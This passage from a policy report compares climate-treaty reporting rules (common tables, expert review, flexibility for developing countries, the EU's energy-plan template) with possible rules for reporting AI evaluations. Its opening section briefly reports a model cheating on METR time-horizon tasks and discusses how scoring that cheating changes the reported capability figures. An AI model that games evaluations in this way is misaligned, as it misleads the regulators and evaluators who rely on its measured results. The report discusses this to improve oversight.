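Treaty drafters could require governments to use one named method, let them choose from a list of recognised methods, or require them to disclose whichever method they used. The climate rules use all three. Parties must use the same warming potentials, and they choose among the IPCC's inventory methods. When a pledge does not fit the IPCC's methods, parties explain their own method under the UNFCCC's accounting guidance.

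| Rule | What a government would have reported for GPT-5.6 Sol | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use this method | 11.3 hours, if the treaty had fixed METR's standard scoring | The single figure hides how much depends on scoring |
| Use a recognised method | Possibly any of the three figures | Nobody has the authority to recognise methods or rank them |
| Disclose the method used | Any of the three figures, with an explanation of the scoring | Readers cannot compare countries that use different methods |

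The best argument for naming one method is that governments will otherwise pick flattering ones. The IPCC's defaults were crude too, and countries learned by using them. But a treaty that had fixed METR's time-horizon method when it was published in March 2025 would have needed an amendment within a year. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, in March it corrected a statistical mistake, and by May it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it updated the measure again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

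The November update also added tasks that a computer cannot easily mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Another institute's staff might have marked them more generously. As tests come closer to real research, their results depend more on who marks them, so a common method would have to cover the choice of markers as well as the tasks.

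A list of recognised methods works for greenhouse gas inventories because the IPCC writes the list and recommends a tier for each key category. Without a similar body for AI, a government could present almost any established test as recognised. Even if it followed METR's procedure closely, it could choose how to score runs in which the model cheated, based on which result it preferred.

The evidence therefore favours disclosure for now. A weak disclosure rule would let a government write "we used METR's method" and give one number. A better one would borrow from the timber rule and require the results under the main alternative choices, so that a reader would see 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours together. It would also reveal the model's cheating, which may matter more to a regulator than the time horizon. Governments would have to agree on a short list of choices to report, such as how cheating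 is scored and which tools the model could use, but not on which choice was right.

Disclosure has already helped outsiders find weaknesses. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR concluded that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low. METR found that most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy, so the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. However, the reviewers had access to non-public material and answers to more than two dozen questions, and readers of a national policy would probably have neither. Naam's criticism also relies on published data from OpenAI and Google. He used little from Anthropic because it had not published data in the same detail.

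Companies can also withhold the evidence behind a method. METR later estimated that AI was helping Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got 1.9 times on the company's own index, compared with Anthropic's published 1.7, because METR included unreleased models. This explains the difference between the figures, but readers cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges. A treaty would need at least to require governments to say what they had left out and whether their conclusions depended on it.

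Treaty members could reasonably tighten the rule once institutes in several countries have separately tested the same model and got results that differ by less than the gap between one leading model and the next. The network's joint exercises could develop into such a trial, but China would have to take part, because it is unlikely to accept a compulsory method that it did not help write.

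## Common tables, the first transparency reports and their expert review

Governments that calculate emissions by the same method can still report them in formats that can't be compared, so the Parties agreed at Glasgow on a common layout for their biennial transparency reports. UNFCCC's *Decision 5/CMA.3* (2022) contains three sets of tables: one for emissions inventories, one for progress on the pledge, and one for the money, technology and training that countries provide, need or receive. It also has outlines for the main report, the inventory document and the expert reviewers' report.

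The decision gives Parties more freedom over the text of their reports than over the tables. It only "encourages" them to follow the outlines, which suggest an order of chapters. The tables fix the columns, the units and often the words that a Party may enter. Adaptation has a chapter in the outline but no common table.

### One progress table, row by row

The most important progress table has the same columns for every Party: the unit of measurement, the value at the starting point, the value in each year of the pledge, the target level, the target date and the progress made. The table below shows how a hypothetical country would fill it in. The country emitted 80 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2010, has pledged to cut this to 60 million by 2030, and emitted 74 million in 2021 and 75 million in 2022.

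| Row | What the Party enters | The example country's first report |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The measure it has chosen, with an entry in every column | Net emissions: 80 million tonnes in 2010, 74 million in 2021, 75 million in 2022; target 60 million in 2030; 5 million below the starting point |
| Total emissions and removals | The total for everything the pledge covers, where applicable | 74 million and 75 million tonnes |
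| Contribution of land use | Forests and other land, if the inventory total leaves them out | Row deleted, because the total includes them |
| Trade in emission cuts (15 rows) | Amounts sold and bought, and the adjusted balance | Rows deleted, because the country does not trade |
| Restated target, starting point, final figure and comparison | The end result, once the Party has data for the target year | Blank until it has data for 2030 |
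| Achievement of the pledge | "Yes" or "no", with an explanation | Blank until then |

In free text, the ministry could write that emissions were 6 million tonnes below their 2010 level, which was true in 2021, and leave out the rise in 2022. The table puts both years next to the target. A reader can see that, 12 years into the 20-year period, the country has made a quarter of the promised cut and its emissions have started to rise again. The last row requires a yes or no answer, which makes it harder for the Party to end with a phrase like "substantial progress".

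A Party may use other formats alongside the table but not instead of it, a rule that settled one of the disputes at Glasgow. Each Party still chooses the indicator, can delete rows it considers inapplicable, and may put a target that depends on foreign support in a box of notes below the table. The decision also includes a table for describing the pledge itself, with its scope and starting point, but its use is voluntary.

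### Codes for missing data

Inventory and support tables contain many cells that a Party cannot or need not fill. The Party enters a code, called a notation key, in each of these cells so that readers can tell one kind of gap from another.

| Code | Meaning | Where Parties use it |
|---|---|---|
| FX | The country is using a flexibility provision, which it must explain | Inventory and progress tables |
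| IE | The figure is included elsewhere, in a broader category | Inventory tables |
| NE | The country has not estimated the figure | Inventory tables |
| NA | The item does not apply | Inventory and support tables |
| UA | The information was not available at the time of reporting | Support tables |
| NR | The country has not reported an item that is voluntary | Support tables |

These codes distinguish a donor that gave no money for a purpose from one that does not know how much it gave. The main progress table has no such codes of its own. FX is little help there, because the decision's outline lists flexibility provisions for estimating the effects of policies and for projections, but none for tracking the indicator. If a government leaves the table empty, readers cannot tell whether it lacked the data, misunderstood the form or preferred not to answer. About a quarter of the Parties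 assessed in the first round left it empty. Parties could fix this with little effort by extending codes such as UA to the progress table when they review the guidelines.

### What the first round added up to

The secretariat's synthesis of the first round covers submissions up to 15 April 2025, three and a half months after the deadline. By then 101 Parties, just over half, had filed a first report, and 109 had filed at least one component, according to UNFCCC. Ninety-eight had filed inventory tables, 84 progress tables and 66 support tables. Eighty-two had filed a separate inventory document, so at least 16 had filed inventory tables without one, although some may have explained their methods in the main report.

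The synthesis covered reports from 66 developing countries. By 5 June 2026, 91 had filed, according to UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026). Twenty-seven of those were least developed countries or small island states, which may file at their own discretion.

Emissions were the easiest figures to combine, because Parties had both a common method and a common table. For the 81 Parties with comparable data, total emissions excluding land use rose by 15.6 per cent between 2005 and 2021, from 31.68 to 36.61 billion tonnes. Their economies grew by 46.6 per cent over the same period. The guidelines call for a series starting in 1990, but developing countries that need flexibility may start later, and so few Parties reported 1990 data that the secretariat started from 2005 instead. It could compare the same group of countries only across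 2005, 2020 and 2021.

The secretariat also found that 50 of the 79 Parties it assessed had made initial progress towards their 2030 targets. UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), a web summary of the findings, puts their share of global emissions at 58.6 per cent. This progress is compatible with the rise in emissions because some countries measure it against forecast growth.

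Parties reported almost 5,000 policies to meet their pledges. The secretariat could sort them because the table allows only three statuses (planned, adopted or implemented) and has a short list of sectors. It found that a quarter were planned or recently adopted. The total is a poor measure of effort, since a national carbon tax and a label for refrigerators each count as one policy. The table has columns for the emission cuts achieved and expected, but adding them up would count some tonnes twice. If a carbon tax and a wind subsidy both help to close the same coal plant, a Party may report the cut under both. C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026) suggests that the Parties find a better way of organising and assessing this information.

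Projections were the weakest part of the emissions data. Developed countries must use the table to project their emissions at least 15 years beyond the next year ending in zero or five, which means to 2040 for a report filed in 2024. Developing countries that need flexibility are only encouraged to provide projections. Only 30 Parties provided them, accounting for 31.7 per cent of emissions in 2020, whereas the 101 reports and other components covered about 75 per cent. Without a projection, a reader would know that the example country emitted 75 million tonnes in 2022 but not whether its current policies were likely to bring emissions down to 60 million.

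### Where a common table was not enough

Parties reported financial support in common tables but had no common definition of climate finance, a gap that developing countries complained about. Thirty-seven Parties reported providing or mobilising an average of $63.17 billion a year in 2021 and 2022. Forty-nine developing countries reported receiving $60.84 billion. These totals measure different things. Providers report separate figures for each of two years, while recipients may include ongoing or planned support as well as money already received. Many recipients did not report at all.

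The tables also make loans look generous. A $100 million loan and a $100 million grant both appear as $100 million at face value. The loan's grant equivalent, the part that amounts to a gift, might be $30 million, but reporting it is voluntary. There is also a problem in the published totals. The secretariat's shares of finance for the three channels add up to 102.7 per cent, so either the categories overlap or one of the figures is wrong.

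Technology transfer is even harder to measure. A developed country lists each activity, its recipient, the type of technology and whether the activity is planned, ongoing or completed. The table has no column for the activity's value or for whether the recipient could run or repair the equipment afterwards. Developing countries have a column for "use, impact and estimated results" in their own table, but they need only complete it to the extent possible. The secretariat could therefore count 1,483 activities, but a training visit could count the same as the delivery of a water treatment plant.

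Loss and damage had neither a table nor an agreed method of assessment. Seventy Parties mentioned it and 61 gave some information, but their accounts ranged from more than 20 pages to a page or less. The secretariat counted more than 350 activities, such as early warning systems, and found that economic loss was the most common type, but it could not say how much countries had lost. Only about 18 per cent of the activities came with a clear statement of whether they were meant to avert, minimise or address the damage, a distinction the Paris Agreement makes.

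Ninety-one of the 101 reports had a chapter on adaptation, where loss and damage belongs, although Parties did not have to write one. A common table could have made these chapters easier to compare, but governments would first have had to agree on what to measure. That is hard because some losses, such as a burial ground lost to the sea, have no market price as a ruined harvest does.

### What expert reviewers may and may not judge

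A report then goes to a technical expert review, in which an international team checks the Party's information on its inventory, its progress and the support it has provided. The reviewers come from a roster kept by the secretariat and take courses that each end in an exam. Experts with experience of earlier UNFCCC reviews can skip exams on material they already know.

The transparency guidelines provide four formats for expert review. In a desk review, the experts work from their own countries. In a centralised review, they meet in one place, and one team can review several countries. In an in-country review, they visit the Party. The guidelines require an in-country review for a first report, but a developing country that needs flexibility may opt for a centralised one. In a simplified review, the secretariat does an initial check of an inventory filed in a year when no transparency report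 is due.

The team issues "recommendations" on items that a Party "shall" report and "encouragements" on the rest. If the example country left out its emissions for 2022, reviewers would recommend that it add them. If it skipped the reference-approach check on its fuel emissions, they would only encourage it to do one, because the guidelines use "should" for that check.

The guidelines forbid reviewers to make political judgements. Reviewers may not assess whether a country's pledge, its domestic policies or the support it gives are adequate. They also may not question the choice of indicators or a developing country's decision to use flexibility. For example, if a country's emissions are rising quickly but it tracks its pledge only by the number of trees planted, reviewers can point out if it has not reported the number for the latest year or explained how the indicator relates to the pledge,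 but they cannot say that it should have chosen a different indicator.

These limits probably made the review acceptable to governments that did not want other states to grade them. They also mean that a clean review is not evidence of good climate policy, because a government with a weak pledge and careful statisticians could get a better review than one with an ambitious pledge and an understaffed ministry.

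Most Parties wrote an adaptation chapter, but the compulsory review does not cover it. At Glasgow the Parties noted that some of them wanted a voluntary review, and asked their technical body to work out how it could be done. Reviewers also do not review a Party's own plans for improving its reporting, though they may discuss these plans with the Party.

The main sanction for a Party that does not follow a recommendation is that later review reports may list the recommendation again, so a gap can reappear in public every two years. The treaty's compliance committee may take up significant and persistent inconsistencies, but only with the consent of the Party concerned.

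By June 2026, many developing countries (more than 20, in the secretariat's usage) had not yet been through a review. Others had found the reviewers' work useful for understanding the guidelines and identifying gaps in their capacity. One Party planned to use the results to improve its projections and rely less on flexibility. Another asked for a manual to help review teams apply the flexibility provisions consistently, which suggests it expected teams to differ. These are early reactions, and the stronger test will be whether countries correct the same gaps in their next reports.

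### What reporting costs governments

The same UNFCCC synthesis describes the burden of preparing the first reports, drawing on ten submissions from countries and negotiating groups as well as the reports of developing countries. It gives no figures for the money or working hours spent. Governments that want more funding have a reason to stress the difficulties, but many of their complaints are specific enough to check.

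Staffing was a problem at every stage. Many governments relied on a few trained people in a central climate unit, and could lose much of their knowledge of the process if one of them resigned. Many also hired international consultants to compile inventories, model future emissions or prepare the information on progress. Some underestimated how long the tables would take and had to rely more on outside help. A consultant can produce an acceptable report, but the ministry may have to pay for the same expertise again two years later.

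Language added to the work, because officials had to interpret detailed guidelines in English, tell mandatory items from optional ones, and use reporting software that was not available in every language they needed. According to C2ES, Parties also found some paragraphs of the guidelines ambiguous or even contradictory.

Many Parties reported that the IPCC's inventory program and the UNFCCC's reporting tools used different names for the same categories and did not work well together. The tools also changed often, and some countries could not connect them to their own databases. The Parties had anticipated such problems in 2021, when they asked the secretariat to compare the category names in the IPCC's manual with those in the new tables and to make the two programs work together. They also asked for the finished tools by June 2024, only six months before the first reports were due. Many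 Parties later said that delays in releasing the tools had made the first round less efficient.

Small island states objected that the tools suited larger countries with higher emissions. A country with one power station has to fill in a form designed for economies with dozens of industries, and its small team may spend much of its time recording which activities the country does not have.

Many developing countries get money from the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects. Many Parties said they had to add money from other donors or their own budgets, and that long delays between applying and being paid disrupted their work. Funding for one report can also run out before the next one begins, which makes it hard to keep trained staff.

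Many governments reported that preparing the reports also improved coordination between ministries and tracking of their pledges, and some built central databases. These gains depend on the arrangements lasting beyond one report, but some Parties said theirs were still temporary, with no law requiring other ministries to supply data regularly.

### The second round

The second reports are due by 31 December 2026, so there is not yet a complete second round to compare with the first. They should cover emissions up to 2024, or 2023 for developing countries that use the longer time limit, and financial support in 2023 and 2024. The main progress table will have new yearly columns next to those for 2021 and 2022. For the example country, these would show whether the rise in 2022 was a brief recovery from the pandemic or the start of a trend.

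Readers can also detect some changes of method by comparing a recalculated starting value in the table with the one in the first report. Few pledges will be ready for a final assessment, because most run to 2030 and Parties with targets for 2025 will not need to report that year's emissions until the third round, due in 2028.

C2ES argues that the Parties should start their review of the guidelines early enough to learn from these reports and from the expert reviews. It proposes clarifying the wording and updating the rules to reflect decisions made since 2018, such as those on carbon markets, without reopening old political disputes. If the Parties cannot agree by 2028, the current guidelines will remain in use, including their ambiguous paragraphs.

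## Flexibility that developing countries grant themselves

The common reporting rules apply both to a ministry with two inventory staff and to Germany's environment agency. To make that workable, the transparency guidelines contain lighter versions of particular rules for "those developing country Parties that need it in the light of their capacities". Each developing country decides for itself whether it needs a lighter version.

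Under the UNFCCC text, for each lighter rule a country uses, it "shall" name the provision, briefly explain what it lacks the capacity to do, and estimate when it will improve. It cannot declare its whole report a simplified one. For example, a government might write that it reports three gases instead of seven because it has no data on refrigerants, and that it expects to have the data by 2028. These statements go in a chapter of the report or in a summary table attached to the inventory, according to *Flexibility and improvement in BTR2* (2026), a set of workshop slides from PATPA, a partnership that supports officials who work on climate reporting.

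Expert reviewers may not question a country's decision to use flexibility or ask whether it could have followed the normal rule. On a plain reading, they can still recommend that it add a missing explanation or date, because both are mandatory. But the country sets the date, and reviewers have no agreed standard for saying that ten years, for example, is too long.

### The twelve lighter rules

The UNFCCC's *Compilation of examples of the application of flexibility provisions* (2026) lists each rule beside its lighter version. Eight of the twelve rules concern the emissions inventory, and four concern policies and projections.

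| Subject | Normal rule | With flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Gases | Seven | Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, plus any of the other four that the pledge or an Article 6 activity covers, or that the country has reported before |
| Time series | Every year from 1990 | The pledge's reference year, and every year from at least 2020 |
| Latest year | No more than two years before filing | No more than three years before filing |
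| Key categories | The largest sources, up to 95 per cent of emissions | The largest sources, up to 85 per cent |
| Insignificant sources | May skip a source below 0.05 per cent of the national total or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower; all skipped sources must stay below 0.1 per cent | 0.1 per cent or 1 million tonnes, whichever is lower; 0.2 per cent for all skipped sources |
| Uncertainty | Estimate it in numbers for all sources | Discuss it in words for key categories, if data for a numerical estimate are lacking |
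| Quality control (two rules) | Write a plan and carry out the checks | Encouraged to do both |
| Effects of policies | Estimate the emission cuts, to the extent possible | Encouraged to do so |
| Projections (three rules) | Provide them for at least 15 years beyond the next year ending in zero or five | Encouraged to provide them; may stop at the pledge's end date and use a simpler method or narrower coverage |

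During its review, a developing country that needs flexibility may also take three weeks instead of two to answer the reviewers' requests, and three months instead of one to comment on the draft review report.

The guidelines limit how far a country can cut back its reporting. It cannot use the flexibility on gases to drop a gas it has already reported, and one guiding principle is that Parties should at least maintain the frequency and quality of reporting they owed under the parent Convention.

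### What the thresholds leave out

A country that emits 200 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, not counting land use, may normally leave out any source that emits less than 100,000 tonnes, or less than 200,000 if it uses the flexibility. The omitted sources must together stay below 200,000 tonnes in the first case and 400,000 in the second. The flexibility therefore raises the limit on total omissions by 200,000 tonnes, or 0.1 per cent of the country's emissions.

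The limits in tonnes apply to countries that emit more than a billion tonnes a year. India emitted about 3.4 billion tonnes in 2022, and 0.1 per cent of that is 3.4 million tonnes, but the lighter rule would let it skip only sources below 1 million tonnes.

The key-category threshold matters more, because it determines which estimates a country should try to improve. The example country might have these sources:

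| Source | Emissions (million tonnes) | Running share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations | 80 | 40% |
| Road transport | 40 | 60% |
| Cattle | 24 | 72% |
| Cement | 16 | 80% |
| Oil refining | 12 | 86% |
| Rice | 8 | 90% |
| Coal mines | 6 | 93% |
| Landfills | 4 | 95% |
| Many small sources | 10 | 100% |

Judged by size alone, the country has eight key categories under the normal rule and five with flexibility, which removes rice, coal mines and landfills. The country still reports the 18 million tonnes from these three, but it may keep using default emission factors for them without justifying the choice. If those defaults were all 30 per cent too low, the inventory would understate emissions by several million tonnes, far more than the 400,000 tonnes that the country may leave out as insignificant.

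### Azerbaijan's entries

Azerbaijan used ten of the twelve lighter rules in its first report. The other two, on the length and detail of projections, did not apply because it provided no projections. Its entries are condensed here from the July 2026 compilation.

| Subject | What Azerbaijan reported | Main constraint it gave | When it expects to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time series (two rules) | 1990 and 2020 to 2022 | Lack of capacity, resources and information on methods; language barriers | "Next BTR cycles" |
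| Gases | Three | Lack of data and expertise | 2026 |
| Key categories | 85 per cent | Limited data and analytical resources | 2030 |
| Insignificant sources | The higher threshold | Limited data and tools | "Next BTR cycles" |
| Uncertainty | Discussion in words | Limited data, and bugs in the IPCC's software | When tools are available |
| Quality control (two rules) | Basic checks | Limited expertise, and difficulty organising outside reviewers | 2025, though one entry also refers to the third report, due in 2028 |
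| Effects of policies | Descriptions without figures | Lack of data, expertise and models | Third report, due in 2028 |
| Projections | None | Lack of data and expertise | Third report, due in 2028 |

Some of these entries would help a donor decide what to pay for. For example, Azerbaijan plans to translate the relevant parts of the IPCC manual into Azerbaijani because people in the farming sector had trouble applying it in another language. Others are less informative. The time frame "next BTR cycles" has no end date, and the date in the uncertainty entry depends partly on someone else fixing the IPCC's software.

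The country may also have claimed more flexibility than it needed. It cited the rule that allows older data, but its data run to 2022, which is recent enough under the normal rule for a report filed in 2024.

### India's entries

India used fewer of the lighter rules and gave longer time frames for meeting the full ones. It reported emissions for 2005, 2020, 2021 and 2022, and expects to need ten years to produce a series from 1990. It estimated the emission cuts its policies had achieved but not those it expected, because many schemes depend on annual budgets and the government often merges schemes. It gave itself five years to add the expected cuts. It also complained that delayed money from the Global Environment Facility had left it less than two years to prepare the report.

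India projects that its emissions, excluding land use, will rise from about 3.4 billion tonnes in 2022 to 4.76 billion in 2030, an increase of 40 per cent. In its projections table, the columns for 2035 and 2040 contain only FX, the code for flexibility, so readers cannot tell whether the government expects emissions to peak in the 2030s. India also gave projections by sector but not by gas.

Two of India's explanations do not fit the rules they cite. India justified the 85 per cent threshold by pointing out that it still uses a default method for road transport, its second-largest source. But that source would be a key category at either threshold, and a separate rule allows the default method for Parties that lack resources. India also claimed flexibility under the paragraph on projections by gas, but the compilation's overview lists no flexibility for that paragraph. It could have cited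 the general rule that allows less detailed projections.

These slips probably did no harm, but India misread the provisions despite its large civil service. Using flexibility can also add work, because a ministry that lacks the staff to fill in one table must explain this in another. One government told the UNFCCC secretariat that countries need clear guidance and sustained support for flexibility to help rather than hinder their reporting.

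### Use in the first reports

Forty-seven of the 66 developing countries in the UNFCCC synthesis, or 71 per cent, used at least one of the twelve lighter rules. The other 19 used none, but they did not necessarily meet every normal rule, since some countries may leave information out without claiming flexibility.

Gaps were most common in the coverage of gases and sources, the estimated effects of policies, and projections. Most countries at PATPA's workshop in Bangkok in February 2026 had used flexibility for their inventories, several for projections and two for the effects of policies. By contrast, all eight countries in the compilation used flexibility for projections and seven used it for the effects of policies. However, an expert group picked those eight as examples for other governments, and the workshop's participants were not a representative sample either.

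Countries were required to give a time frame for improving, but in nearly half of all uses of flexibility they gave none. When they did, they most often chose 2025 or the second report, and only a few chose 2028 or later. Most countries that used the lighter rules on uncertainty or on the first year of the series aimed to improve in time for the second report, while many of those reporting fewer gases planned to add the rest by 2028.

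Of the 66 countries, 25 outlined plans for improving their reports, so at least 22 of the 47 that used flexibility had no plan. The guidelines are less strict about plans than about time frames: a Party "should" include plans "to the extent possible". Forty countries set out clear needs for training or other support, compared with the 25 that outlined plans.

### Fixed categories and free choice

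Under the 1992 Convention, a state's reporting rules depended on whether it was listed in Annex I. The developed countries on that list filed detailed inventories every year, and all other countries filed simpler reports less often. The list hardly changed as some countries outside it grew rich. The Paris rules replaced most of this division but gave the least developed countries and small island states a separate discretion.

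| | The Convention's list | Flexibility | Discretion for least developed countries and small island states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Every country outside Annex I | Any developing country that decides it lacks capacity | Members of the two groups |
| What becomes lighter | The whole set of reporting rules | The named rules it chooses | The duty to submit the information at all |
| What the country must explain | Nothing | The rule, the constraint and the time frame | Nothing |
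| When it ends | If the country joins the list | When the country stops claiming it | When a least developed country leaves that group; small island states keep it |

The change is easiest to see in countries that the old list treated alike, such as Brazil and India, which were both outside Annex I. In its first report, Brazil followed the normal rule on seven of the eight inventory subjects, with a full series from 1990, and used flexibility only for one minor gas, nitrogen trifluoride. The old division would not have required this, and readers would have had no simple way to see how far Brazil's reporting had moved ahead of India's.

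The discretion given to the poorest and smallest states comes with much lighter requirements. A country that uses it need not say which information is missing or why. Many of these states have still filed first reports, so they evidently saw some benefit in reporting.

### Bringing states in

C2ES describes flexibility as "intended to broaden participation and enable iterative learning". Officials who prepare the reports make a similar claim, and the message from a 2025 PATPA meeting was that flexibility had allowed developing countries to prepare a "complete" report despite their limited capacities. A report that covers only three gases and has no projections can be "complete" in this sense because it still satisfies the rules.

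The filing figures are consistent with this. Some developing countries had rejected common guidelines before Katowice, yet 91 developing countries had filed reports under them by June 2026. But foreign funding also helped, and 27 of the 91 are least developed or small island states, which could have stayed out without using flexibility. The figures cannot show how many of the others would have refused to report under a single strict rule.

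Letting countries choose their own flexibility also means reviewers don't have to tell a government that it had the money and staff to do better. That would fit badly with guidelines that promise a "non-intrusive" process "respecting national sovereignty". Countries don't seem to claim all the flexibility available to them, as Brazil's inventory and the 19 countries that used none suggest.

### Staying behind

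The opposite worry is that a country can keep its lighter rules indefinitely, because the guidelines do not limit how often it may renew a flexibility. Some governments already treat the time frame as the length of time they are allowed to use the flexibility. India wrote that it "plans to avail this flexibility provision for an additional 10 years" for its key categories, though it also promised to improve its data in that time.

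Rich developing countries can use the lighter rules too. The United Arab Emirates, an oil exporter, used six. It explained its difficulties at length, noting for example that three different bodies had compiled its inventories over the years and that staff had trouble finding the earlier files. But it gave the time frame as "under assessment" for four of the six rules, and as three to four reporting cycles, or six to eight years, for the other two.

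Kenya attributed its omission of projections to a "lack of capacity to report projections", which restates the omission. It had measured its first pledge against a forecast for 2030, so it had some modelling. The omitted projection differs from that forecast because it has to include the effect of current policies, but a fuller explanation would have said what capacity was missing.

Some explanations are much better. South Africa said it lacked data for 1990 to 1999 because, under apartheid, figures on major emitting sectors were not readily available and the law restricted access to some of them. It was compiling the missing years and hoped to finish by 2028, so anyone can check then whether it has.

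The first reports therefore give more support for letting countries choose their own flexibility than for leaving their dates unexamined. When the Parties review the guidelines, they could let each country keep choosing but require it to list the dates it gave last time and explain any it missed. Reviewers would only have to check that the list was there, not judge the country's capacity.

### Dates that fall due in the second reports

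The second reports are the first real test, because many countries chose that round as their deadline. The compilation can already be used to check projections.

| Country | Projections in the first report | When it expected to improve |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | None, because the government was still checking the results | Second report |
| Lebanon | None | Second report |
| Philippines | Used all three lighter rules | Second report, if it received support |
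| Kenya | None | 2028, if it received adequate support |
| Azerbaijan | None | Third report, due in 2028 |
| South Africa | To 2030, national total only | 2028 |
| India | To 2030, by sector but not by gas | Five years for the longer period, ten for the gases |
| United Arab Emirates | Used the exemption from providing them | "Under assessment" |

Brazil's promise should be the easiest to keep, because it already had the results and only needed to validate them. If Brazil and Lebanon provide projections, and the Philippines does so with support, that would suggest that countries take the dates seriously. If they give new dates instead, a specific reason, such as a grant that never arrived, would justify the delay better than the old explanation repeated word for word.

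A fair count would follow the same 66 countries from one round to the next. Another 25 had filed first reports by June 2026, and late filers may well have weaker systems, so adding them could make flexibility look more common even if every early filer had improved. A country that files no second report should also count as not having improved. Otherwise, flexibility could look less common because the weakest reporters had dropped out.

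## The European Union's template for national energy and climate plans

The European Union's content rule for its own members is much stricter than the Paris list. *Regulation (EU) 2018/1999*, known as the Governance Regulation, dates from 11 December 2018, four days before the Parties adopted the Katowice rules. Each member state writes its own ten-year national energy and climate plan, but an annex to the regulation sets the order of its chapters and lists many of the figures it must contain. The European Commission, the EU's executive, assesses every draft and can recommend changes.

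### Shared targets and national figures

The EU has set itself several targets for 2030 but has divided only some of them among its members.

| Subject | Union target for 2030 | Who sets the national figure |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | Net emissions 55 per cent below 1990 | EU law, for sectors such as road transport, buildings and agriculture, and for land use |
| Renewable energy | 42.5 per cent of final energy consumption | The member state |
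| Energy efficiency | Final energy consumption 11.7 per cent below an earlier forecast | The member state |
| Electricity links with neighbours | At least 15 per cent of generating capacity | The member state |

A plan therefore contains binding limits copied from EU law and contributions the government chooses itself. The Regulation requires member states to "collectively ensure" that their renewables contributions add up to the Union target. If the total falls short, it is hard to say which government has failed. Paris pledges have the same problem, but the EU gave the Commission a procedure for dealing with it.

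### What the template fixes

Annex I divides each plan into five chapters: the process of preparing the plan, national objectives, policies, the current situation and projections, and the expected impact of the planned policies. Governments must cover decarbonisation, energy efficiency, energy security, the internal energy market, and research and competitiveness. Another part of the annex lists the data behind the projections, such as population, GDP and fuel prices.

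Governments must provide two projections, one based only on existing policies and one that adds planned policies. The Paris list does not require these in a pledge. Suppose a government promises that renewables will supply 38 per cent of its energy in 2030. If its existing policies lead to 29 per cent and its planned ones raise that to 34, the plan shows that the government has no policy for the last four points. The comparison must also extend ten years beyond the plan, to 2040 for the first round.

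The Regulation also defines planned policies as those that are under discussion and have "a realistic chance of being adopted and implemented". An adopted policy requires an official decision. A government can still be optimistic about a measure's chances in parliament, but it has to classify each measure as either planned or adopted.

Some items depend on the government's own judgement. A state must include an objective for reducing energy poverty only if it finds that a "significant number" of households are affected, but it must first estimate that number, so it cannot skip the subject by calling it inapplicable. Governments must also publish the assumptions and methods behind their projections, subject to data protection, statistical restrictions and commercial confidentiality.

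### From draft to progress report

| Step | First plan, 2021–2030 | Mid-term update | Next plan, 2031–2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government submits a draft | 31 December 2018 | 30 June 2023 | 1 January 2028 |
| Latest date for Commission recommendations | End of June 2019 | End of December 2023 | 1 July 2028 |
| Government submits the final text | 31 December 2019 | 30 June 2024 | 1 January 2029 |

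While preparing the draft, the government must consult the public and its neighbours. It attaches a summary of the public's views, and its final plan must explain how it considered other states' comments.

The Commission then assesses the draft and may recommend, for example, a higher renewables contribution or an additional policy. The government must take "due account" of the recommendations in its final plan, and if it does not address one, or a substantial part of one, it must publish its reasons. The Paris rules also require a government to explain why its pledge is fair, but under this comply-or-explain rule it must answer a specific objection from an institution that knows its figures. If it merely praised its own efforts, readers could see that it had not answered the objection.

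In the mid-term update, a government may keep or raise its renewables and efficiency contributions but not lower them. Every two years from March 2023, it also files a progress report, which includes a comparison of actual investment with the original assumptions. If the Commission finds that a country has made too little progress, it issues recommendations and expects the government to explain in its next report how it responded or why it did not act.

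If a state does not submit a draft plan, the Commission still assumes a contribution for that state when checking whether the national figures add up. It can also prepare estimates for a country whose emissions projections are incomplete, after consulting that country. Under the Paris rules, by contrast, missing information usually stays missing until the Party provides it.

### The renewables formula

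When the national renewables contributions fall short of the Union target, the Commission uses a formula in Annex II to assess which governments should do more. The formula starts with the country's binding renewables target for 2020 and adds four amounts:

contribution = 2020 target + flat rate + wealth + potential + interconnection

The first three of these additions each account for 30 per cent of the rise the Union needs, and interconnection accounts for the remaining 10 per cent. That rise is 22.5 percentage points, from the Union's 2020 target of 20 per cent to 42.5 per cent. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical country whose 2020 target was 16 per cent. It leaves out the scaling that makes the national figures add up exactly.

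| Part of the formula | Average addition (points) | The country compared with the EU average | Result (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 target | – | – | 16.0 |
| Flat rate | 6.75 | Same for everyone | 6.75 |
| GDP per head | 6.75 | 120 per cent | 8.1 |
| Potential for renewables, from an energy model | 6.75 | 80 per cent | 5.4 |
| Electricity links with neighbours | 2.25 | 60 per cent | 1.35 |
| Total | | | 37.6 |

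The Commission would therefore expect about 38 per cent. The formula caps the wealth and interconnection indices at 150 per cent of the average, so the wealth part could add at most about 10 points.

If the country accepts 38 per cent, the Regulation also requires it to plan for at least 18 per cent of the increase by 2022, 43 per cent by 2025 and 65 per cent by 2027. Its renewable share would then be about 20, 25.5 and 30 per cent in those years.

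The formula is a fairness standard, with weights for wealth and opportunity that governments and the European Parliament accepted in advance. Climate negotiators have never agreed on a comparable standard for emissions. Governments and the Parliament may have accepted the formula more easily because its result is only indicative. A government can also ask the Commission to consider circumstances the formula misses, if it has described them in its plan.

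### Bulgaria moved and Belgium did not

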